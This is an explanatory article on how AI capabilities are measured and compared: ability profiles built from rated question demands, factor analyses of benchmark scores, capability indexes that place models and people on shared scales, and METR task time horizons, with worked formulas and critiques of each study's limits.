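In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (August 2026) adapted the method to assess which work suits which AI system. They chose 18 capabilities and wrote a rubric for each, including working memory, planning, theory of mind and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight). GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both rated about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks with these rubrics.

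The two raters disagreed so much about attention and prospective memory (remembering to do what one planned) that Prunty and colleagues dropped both. Many of the remaining 16 demands tended to be high on the same questions, so the researchers merged the 16 into eight groups. One group, called information integration and control, combined working memory with metacognition, cognitive flexibility and pattern recognition.

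Their statistical model assumes that a system's weakest relevant ability does most to decide whether it succeeds. For each demand in a question, it takes the margin m, which is the system's ability minus the demand level, and combines the margins as follows:

log-odds of success = α − ln(average of e^(−m))

The constant α is the same for every system. Suppose α is 0 and a system exceeds one demand by 3 but falls short of another by 1. The plain average of these margins is 1, which would give a 73% chance of success. The formula gives about −0.3, or a 42% chance, because the shortfall counts for more than the surplus.

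Prunty and colleagues profiled three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and GPT-5 nano). The OpenAI models are all small versions, so the results don't compare the two companies' best models.

| Capability | Correct answers on questions that need it | Average ability | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 59.0% | 5.59 | 6.25 |
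| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 | 5.03 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Episodic memory (events) | 56.0% | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 | 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses) | 56.8% | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The systems had broadly similar profiles, scoring highest on facts, language and social understanding. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly for planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next-best system, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37.

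In the other half of the study, 410 employees in six kinds of job picked the five activities that mattered most in their work. For each activity, they chose the five most important capabilities and divided 100 points among them. Prunty and colleagues used the points to weight an average of each system's abilities, which they call its suitability for the activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 activities, largely because employees gave weight to knowledge, language and planning for nearly every activity. Averaged over the six systems, suitability was highest for administrative work (3.47) and lowest for using physical tools (2.43).

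Writing code scored only 2.76, below building rapport at 3.18. Prunty and colleagues offer a plausible reason for this strange result. Human programmers rely on planning and remembered procedures, but a model may write good code in some other way, so an account of what a job demands of people can mislead. The coding score is also uncertain because only about 20 employees rated that task.

Nobody has yet compared these suitability scores with how well the systems do the work. Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves, and it recovered the shapes of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. But they used the same formula to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the test shows that the calculation works if the formula is right, but not whether real systems fail in the way the formula assumes. The scores also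 reflect how important a capability is to a job, not how much of it the job requires, so they can't be converted into a probability of success. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try out, but not in place of a trial.

### What the levels can and cannot compare

Both studies rely on language models as raters. In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the questions, helped remove faulty ones, served as one of two graders and was among the 15 models tested. Predictions on familiar tasks were most accurate for GPT-4o itself (0.88), but they were nearly as accurate for Llama-3.1-405B (0.87), so GPT-4o's multiple roles probably made little difference. The choice of rater may matter more. In the workplace study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with Gemini 3 Flash's at 0.81 for theory of mind but only 0.39 for working memory, so a different rater could noticeably change a working-memory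 profile. Human raters are not a perfect standard either, since cultural differences caused some of the disagreements among those in ADeLe. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) accept that every such list of abilities reflects a culture.

Abilities are also hard to measure separately when the demands on them rise together. In ADeLe, the demand for learning and abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two others. Keeping only questions on which no other demand is higher doesn't fully separate them, because another demand can be equally high. A question rated 4 for both logic and natural science counts towards both curves, so a model that is weak at logic will also appear to know less science. Merging the demands, as Prunty and colleagues did, avoids false precision, but working memory can't then be measured on its own.

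The two teams disagree about whether a level means the same thing on different scales. Prunty and colleagues define levels within each capability and say that a 4 in working memory need not equal a 4 in theory of mind. Zhou and colleagues intend their levels to match across scales, and use the rule about how many people could answer to align them. But they based the rule on rough judgement, and it looks doubtful in places. Level 3 knowledge corresponds roughly to secondary school, yet the rule implies that only one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question. Romero and Martínez-Plumed are trying to replace the rule with estimates from human test results.

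As with the OECD's ratings, a profile without matched levels can't establish that a system is better at one thing than at another. The table of workplace abilities seems to make such a comparison, since it puts semantic memory 5.3 points above object permanence. On the scale Prunty and colleagues use, each point multiplies ability by about 2.7, so the systems would be some 200 times as good at remembering facts as at keeping track of hidden objects. That ratio is hard to interpret, particularly when the systems' accuracy on the two sets of questions was 59.0% and 45.8%. The statistical model also assumes that one extra level has the same effect on every scale, which the definition of the levels doesn't guarantee. And few questions demanded more than level 3 of any ability, so a score near 6 for semantic memory mostly means that systems rarely failed because they lacked facts.

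As with benchmark scores, comparing systems on one scale is much safer, and it can reveal unevenness when their order changes from one scale to another. GPT-4o mini scored 4.93 for language and GPT-5 nano 2.22, but GPT-5 nano led by 4.19 to 2.21 for information integration and control. Similarly, in ADeLe, the largest models without reasoning training had the advantage in knowledge, while much smaller reasoning models did well on logic and mathematics. If the ratings are sound, no single ranking of the models is right for every ability, though we can't tell how uneven any one model is.

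## Whether abilities improve together

GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-5 nano at language and worse at handling information, which suggests that abilities can improve separately. But large tables of benchmark scores seem to show abilities improving together. A model that scores higher than others on one test usually does so on most tests, and a single general factor often accounts for more of the variation among models than Spearman's *g* does among people. The methods behind that finding ignore some features of the scores, so it helps to start with a small table.

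### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. Suppose four models have taken two tests. We first convert their scores to z-scores, which here compare each model with the other models, not with people.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Mathematics z-score | Reading z-score | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
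| A | 20 | 60 | −1.34 | −0.45 | −1.79 | −0.89 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.45 | −1.34 | −1.79 | 0.89 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.79 | −0.89 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.89 |

When two tests are positively correlated, the first component is in effect the sum of their z-scores and the second is the difference. Here the sums have a variance of 3.2 and the differences 0.8, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variation and the second for 20%. The first separates the weaker models, A and B, from the stronger ones, C and D. The second separates the models that are relatively better at mathematics from those that are relatively better at reading.

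The correlation between these two tests is 0.6. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, and r is positive, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K.

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 54% of the variance in standardized scores. If they correlate at 0.73, it accounts for 75%. With only two tests, it would account for 50% even if they were unrelated, so a large share means less when there are few tests.

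Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis, but it sets aside the part of each score that is specific to one test, such as trouble with an odd answer format, and looks for patterns in what the tests share. Both methods need a rule for how many components or factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps only those larger than the ones usually found in a table of random numbers of the same size.

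### From three factors to one

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modelling. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so a change that helps one ability may harm another.

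The sample was too small to settle the question. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a standard measure of fit, for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it. The next-best model scored 1.04. The two OpenAI models account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in reasoning scores. Burnell and colleagues found much the same factors with a second method better suited to small samples, but no method can make up for having so few models that reason well.

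Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied many more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, which is also more than is usual in people.

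The researchers expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and they settled on one that combined knowledge and reading into a single factor. Two of the three reading tests were history sections of MMLU, the same multiple-choice exam that supplied all the knowledge questions, so the combined factor doesn't show that knowledge and reading are one ability in a language model.

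The lowest correlation in the study, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Half the models scored no more than about 31% on one set and 29% on the other, where guessing gives 25%, so many of the differences in their scores were probably due to luck. Correlations between tests depend on how hard the tests are for the models as well as on which abilities the tests measure.

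Haznitrama and colleagues also found one factor in more recent data. It accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

### A component that separates Claude

The general pattern is weaker in Epoch AI's data, which cover a wider range of tasks, including video and computer use. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, reports that the first component captured about half of the variation in scores. The component's main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

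A second component only just stood out from random noise. It gives positive weight to tests in which a model carries out long tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI links this pattern to Anthropic's priorities. A high score means that a model is better at computer tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its overall ability would suggest. Newer Claude models do well on FrontierMath, so the relative weakness in mathematics may no longer hold.

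*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses nearly the same data to give each model a single capability score. The paper finds that this score predicts benchmark results well, even though one model may lead in coding and another in tasks that combine text and images.

Few models have been run on every test, and the missing scores complicate the component analysis. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Suppose a model is good at coding and poor at vision, but its vision hasn't been tested. If the five models with the most similar results on other tests are good at vision, its estimated vision score will be too high. The general component would then look stronger than it is, because the completed table would show the model as good at both coding and vision.

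In a later analysis, Epoch AI avoided this problem by comparing benchmarks two at a time, using only models that had taken both. It calculated rank correlations, which depend on the order of the models and not on the gaps between their scores. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so models' ranks on a mathematics test predict their ranks on a coding test almost as well as their ranks on another mathematics test. Individual correlations are much less certain, because some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

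### Whether the general factor is splitting

Krakauer looked at how the general factor changes over time. His table covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the cells are empty, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounts for 90% of the variation in their scores.

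He also calculates the effective dimensionality, which estimates how many separate dimensions the scores really have. It uses the eigenvalue (λ) of each component, the amount of variance it captures when every test contributes 1:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_K)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_K²)

The result is 1 if one component captures everything and K if all the components are equally large. In the example with two tests, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, which gives 4 ÷ 2.72, or about 1.5. Krakauer's eigenvalues are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so

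effective dimensionality = 5.03² ÷ (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 ÷ 20.39 ≈ 1.24.

(His own figure is 1.23; the difference comes from rounding.) The five tests distinguish these models almost as a single test would.

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods, leaving out GPQA Diamond so that he could include more of them.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
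|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He argues that the general factor was strongest while every company was training larger versions of the same kind of model, and weakened as companies began to specialise. In the last period, which includes reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, a second component appears, which he thinks separates long searches for an answer from broad recall.

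Four models are too few to support that conclusion. By a rough calculation, random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is close to what we would expect if the tests were unrelated. But such a small sample could also produce 64% if the general factor were as strong as before. Krakauer acknowledges that the two-factor structure is only a description, because parallel analysis can't be used on so few models. Where he could use it, it never supported a second factor.

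The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on eight models for the first figure and seven for the second. With samples of that size, correlations for a single pair of tests would differ by chance by as much as 0.90 and 0.73 do about two times in five. The saturation of MMLU and GSM8K could also have contributed to the fall. The small differences that remain between models' scores are due as much to luck as to ability, so correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely related as before.

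Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from removing the first component and correlating what remains. Seven of the ten correlations become negative, the mean correlation is −0.24, and he concludes that gaining one ability weakens another. But the negative mean mostly results from the method. If we subtract a student's average from each of five exam marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so some are negative whenever others are positive. Removing a component that weights five tests almost equally has the same effect, and would produce a mean correlation of about −0.25 even if gaining one ability never weakened another. The individual correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond stay positively correlated, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, so there may be smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

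Newer data don't show the general factor splitting. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used Artificial Analysis scores from July 6, 2026. The table covers 12 benchmarks and has 421 rows, each for one model at one reasoning setting. Zhu analyzed only the 96 rows with every score. The first component captured 79.4% of the variation, and parallel analysis again kept only one factor. The benchmarks differ from Krakauer's, so we can't infer a trend from the two percentages, but a general factor that had been splitting since 2024 should have looked weaker.

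### Holding release date constant

All these correlations arise partly because later models are better at nearly everything. The effect is strongest when a benchmark covers a long period. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, which runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its rankings to differ from those of other tests.

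Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the score that a model's release date predicts on each test from its actual score. The correlations between the remaining differences then show whether models that are unusually good at mathematics for their release date also tend to be unusually good at coding. Krakauer and Zhu both did this. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) similarly corrected for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

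| Study | Measure | Held constant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks | First component's share | Release date | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks | Mean correlation | Release date | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks | First factor's share of common variance | Release date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 19 tasks | Mean rank correlation | Model size | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general pattern weakens each time but doesn't disappear. In Krakauer's data, all ten correlations stay positive. The size of the drop is uncertain, since Zhu's 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. Zhu found a drop of 14.9 points when using one row for each reasoning setting, and 24.1 points when using one row per model.

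Holding the release date constant doesn't remove every outside influence. Companies release small models alongside their flagships, and the small ones are usually worse at most things, so size can produce correlations even among models from the same month. Companies also prepare their models for the same well-known tests. If a developer does this thoroughly for MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, its models will score well for their date on all three, whether or not one ability helps the others, so correlations alone can't distinguish a shared ability from separate work on each test.

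The correction can also remove too much, because the shared upward trend is part of the evidence on whether abilities rise together from one generation of models to the next. The corrected figures show only whether a model that is ahead of that trend in one ability is also ahead in others.

### Hidden abilities and model size

Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis compares two ways of explaining benchmark scores. Latent-factor models, from psychology, infer hidden abilities from the scores without accounting for model size. Scaling laws, from computer science, predict performance from model size or training computation. A newer kind of scaling law first reduces the scores to a few principal components and makes its predictions from those.

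Kearns's own model combines the two approaches. It assumes that size influences several hidden abilities, which influence the scores, and that each test has its own error. Kearns fitted all the statistical models to results from 4,395 open language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and language model size explained about 47% of the differences on that factor. In the combined model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on tasks such as counting objects, the second on common sense and sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

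The dominant factor may have broken up because the combined model also converts the scores to a logistic scale, rather than because it includes size. When Kearns made only that conversion, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as in the combined model. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. How dominant the general factor looks therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, which is the y-axis problem again.

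Prediction is a fairer way to compare the methods, since each has to estimate scores that weren't used to fit it. Kearns held back one task at a time and used the weaker models' scores on it to predict those of the strongest fifth. The mean squared error averaged 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for the scaling law based on principal components and 1.16 for the combined model. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. But size alone did much worse than either, so the other test scores contain a good deal of information about a model's abilities that its size doesn't provide.

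Zhu ran a similar test on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. A model's average on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation in a held-back score, and three factors explained 80.8%. This small improvement was larger than chance would explain, even though parallel analysis had kept only one factor. It appeared only with linear prediction methods. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, but those predicted less accurately overall. A single number captures most of the differences between these models, and a few more probably add a little.

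### Why high correlations are compatible with jagged profiles

A strong general factor is compatible with jagged profiles, because two abilities can be perfectly correlated even when one improves much faster than the other. The formula for the correlation between scores x and y on two tests shows why:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the mean scores. Suppose one ability always follows the other according to y = a + bx, with b greater than zero. Then:

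1. The mean of y is a + bx̄, so y − ȳ = b(x − x̄), and a has dropped out.
2. The top of the fraction becomes b × Σ(x − x̄)².
3. The bottom becomes √[b² × (Σ(x − x̄)²)²], which is also b × Σ(x − x̄)².

So r = 1, whatever the values of a and b. If a is 10 and b is 0.1, as in these four imaginary releases, memory rises a tenth as fast as mathematics.

| Release | Mathematics | Memory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
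| 1 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| 3 | 60 | 16 | 44 |
| 4 | 80 | 18 | 62 |

Scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so the first component captures 100% of the variation and the effective dimensionality is 1. Yet the gap between the scores grows from 8 points to 62. If people average 50 on both tests with a standard deviation of 15, the jaggedness index rises from 0.27 to 2.07.

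The two methods give different results because they calculate z-scores differently. Principal component analysis uses the models' own mean and spread on each test, which stretches memory's small gains until they look as large as those in mathematics. The jaggedness index uses the human mean and spread, so the difference in gains remains visible.

Real scores show the same pattern, though less exactly. In Krakauer's data, MATH scores rose by about 34 percentage points a year and MMLU scores by about 9, yet the two tests have nearly equal weights in the component that captures 90% of the variation.

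Such an analysis can't include an ability that hasn't improved at all. If every model in a table scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the standard deviation would be zero and the correlation with any other test would be undefined. Researchers would have to leave the test out, and the general factor would look just as strong without it.

The tables also leave out abilities that few developers test. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of vision, working memory or speed. Zhu dropped the only benchmark that used images, because keeping it would have cut the 96 complete rows to 66 at most. None of the studies reports testing what a model remembers between sessions. The general factor in these studies mostly describes text-based knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it is weak evidence that vision or long-term memory will improve along with those abilities.

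## Rates of improvement in different abilities

Correlations don't show which abilities improve fastest, because they ignore how steeply each score rises. To compare rates, researchers need a scale that stays the same as new benchmarks replace old ones. They have built one such scale from benchmark scores and another from how long tasks take people.

### One capability score for every benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces a model's results on many benchmarks to one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind it:

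expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases relative to difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, without using release dates, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

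ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, so the expected score is 72%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08.

| Capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

A model whose ability score rises from 140 to 150 gains 47 points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML, although the formula includes only one ability. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore rise at very different rates even if every ability is improving at the same rate.

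Joining benchmarks in this way lets researchers follow progress for longer than any one test remains useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, found that leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on its original scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper assumes a single capability, so it gives one rate for all abilities, and differences between them show up as prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

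Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using them to compare rates of improvement. The method rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so if mathematics had improved twice as fast as software engineering for three years, their curves would still have the same overall slope. The indexes are useful for spotting a sudden jump, or a model that is unusually good in one domain. For example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

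### Why people don't fit on one scale

Capability scores would be more informative if they included people for comparison. In General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, researchers added groups of people to the table of benchmark results as if they were models. When they kept all 38 benchmarks, average people ranked as more capable than experts. This was because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for them but have been hard for models, while highly educated non-specialists had mostly taken difficult science exams.

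More data would help, but one scale still can't describe both people and models. In the lab's figures, science and engineering graduates score 98% on ARC-AGI, while people with advanced training in other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below guessing. The lab puts both in a group called skilled generalists. Under the formula, their capability must lie above ARC-AGI's difficulty and below GPQA's:

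D(ARC-AGI) < C(people) < D(GPQA)

Many models have shown the reverse pattern, which requires

D(GPQA) < C(model) < D(ARC-AGI).

ARC-AGI can't be both easier and harder than GPQA, so no choice of numbers fits both.

The lab first worked around this by removing eight benchmarks that people find easy. The human groups then fell into the expected order, and models passed the domain experts in 2025. However, this also removed many of the abilities in which models trailed people, so the result covers only technical and scientific tests. The projected date for passing the top performers, October 2027, is also weakly supported, because that group's level rests on two scores of 90%, one from the top GeoBench player and one from a mathematics olympiad medallist.

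### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four. Its method, multidimensional item response theory, infers the abilities from benchmark totals, unlike the studies that rated the demands of individual questions. The expected score becomes

expected score = g + (1 − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and each a is the benchmark's weight on one of them. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-choice exam.

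Suppose a person has an ability of 2 in puzzle-solving and 0 in science, while an AI model has 0 and 3. A puzzle test with no guessing gives puzzle-solving a weight of 1 and science a weight of 0.2, and has a difficulty of 1. The person should score 73% and the model 40%. A four-choice science exam reverses the weights and has a difficulty of 2, so the person should score 38% and the model 80%. Measuring the two abilities separately can account for both results, which a single scale could not.

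The weighted sum lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, but Prunty and colleagues assumed that the weakest relevant ability matters most. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The lab entered people as nine groups: average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, a committee of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of secondary-school students. It then named each of the four abilities, or axes, after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on it. The table gives the leading models' positions at the end of August 2026.

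| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, and VPCT, a visual test | Probably above average people, below experts | Domain experts in spring 2027, top performers in mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
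| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but only older models took the tests | No forecast |

The lab calculated the dates by measuring how fast the record score on each axis had risen over a year and a half, then extending the trend line.

A calculation with four abilities predicted left-out scores far better than one with a single ability, and clearly better than one with three, so the scores contain more than one dimension. Because the calculation had not used those scores, this is stronger evidence for separate abilities than a general factor's share of the variation. It doesn't show how fast each ability is improving. Each axis has its own arbitrary units, so a steeper line doesn't mean faster progress. The dates on which models pass the same group of people are easier to compare, provided that the group's position on each axis is reliable.

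### How much of the forecast comes from data

Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of axes. The lab had to add two assumptions before the runs agreed. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees are at least as good as their members. The second is that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, with larger gains when more time has passed between releases.

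The assumption about releases is sensible, and it improved the predictions. The ordering of people did not improve them when the lab added it alone. But assuming improvement makes rates harder to measure, because when a new model has few scores on an axis, part of its apparent progress comes from that assumption. On the older question-answering tests, recent models' positions come from the assumption rather than from results, because nobody has run the current models on the tests that define the axis. The lab sensibly made no forecast for that axis.

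The human data is even sparser. None of the domain experts or top performers in the lab's table took any of the three tests that define fluid intelligence, so their position on that axis must come from other tests and from the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists. The skilled generalists have one relevant score, 98% on ARC-AGI, which may be the figure that came from one person solving the private puzzles. For agentic capabilities, the table has no human scores on the three defining tests. The forecast dates for when AI will pass experts on these axes therefore depend on expert performance that nobody has measured directly.

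Even after the lab added its assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average people in fluid intelligence but about to pass every human group in agentic capabilities. Both placements explained the scores equally well. The data therefore aren't enough to determine whether the best models of August 2026 were better or worse than the average person at unfamiliar puzzles, so projecting when they would pass an expert is very ambitious. The lab's own 95% intervals extend years beyond the headline dates.

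What the tests measure limits the result on the scientific axis, though it seems firmer because the lab puts the chance that models have passed each human group at 85% to 95%. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. On the chemistry questions, people with chemistry doctorates scored 0.433 and the best model 0.809. Adjusted for guessing, the experts' score is equivalent to knowing only about a quarter of the answers, and the model's to knowing about three-quarters.

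This axis is better understood as mostly showing breadth of recall, and the lab interprets it in much the same way. Trained chemists know a quarter of the answers on the test, so it must cover far more than any one chemist learns. That gives an enormous advantage to a model trained on text from every branch of chemistry, whether or not it could plan an experiment. Every model on the axis since 2023 scores higher than the human experts, but it would be absurd to conclude that these models are better at doing science.

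The forecasts also assume a constant rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The lab's 18-month window includes months on both sides of that change. If the whole field had sped up as much, the forecasts' straight lines would give dates that are too late. But Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, and its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. GPT-6 Astra's score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in September is a more direct reason to think the forecast for fluid intelligence needs redoing.

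### Measuring tasks in human time

An hour has the same length in every domain, so human working time offers a unit that doesn't depend on a fitted scale. METR uses it to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled professional, then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. In a simple form,

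chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. If β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the model should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

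The longest record is for software. Except for the last row, these figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Software horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
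| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The last range, from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% success exceeded that limit, but according to Every's *The Fallacy of the 16-hour Agent*, its horizon at 80% success was only a little over three hours.

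The software horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so the change of tasks raised estimated yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to nearly 7-fold. A difference of that size between mathematics and software would therefore not be good evidence that one was improving faster.

Capability scores and time horizons agree well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' horizons, and when the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The two measures are no longer independent, because METR's horizons are among the 59 benchmarks that feed the index, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have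 no good y-axis* notes that both measures showed progress speeding up in 2024, which may reflect a shared fault in measurement.

### Different lengths, similar doubling times

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across domains. Software, contest mathematics and science questions all had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model clicks and types on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR repeats the general finding on its 2026 page, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

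| Domain | Horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time then | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 to 3 hours or more | 2 to 6 months | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Mathematics | About 1 to 3 hours or more | 2 to 6 months | Around 3 hours on one set of problems |
| Science questions | About 1 to 3 hours or more | 2 to 6 months | GPQA Diamond nearly saturated |
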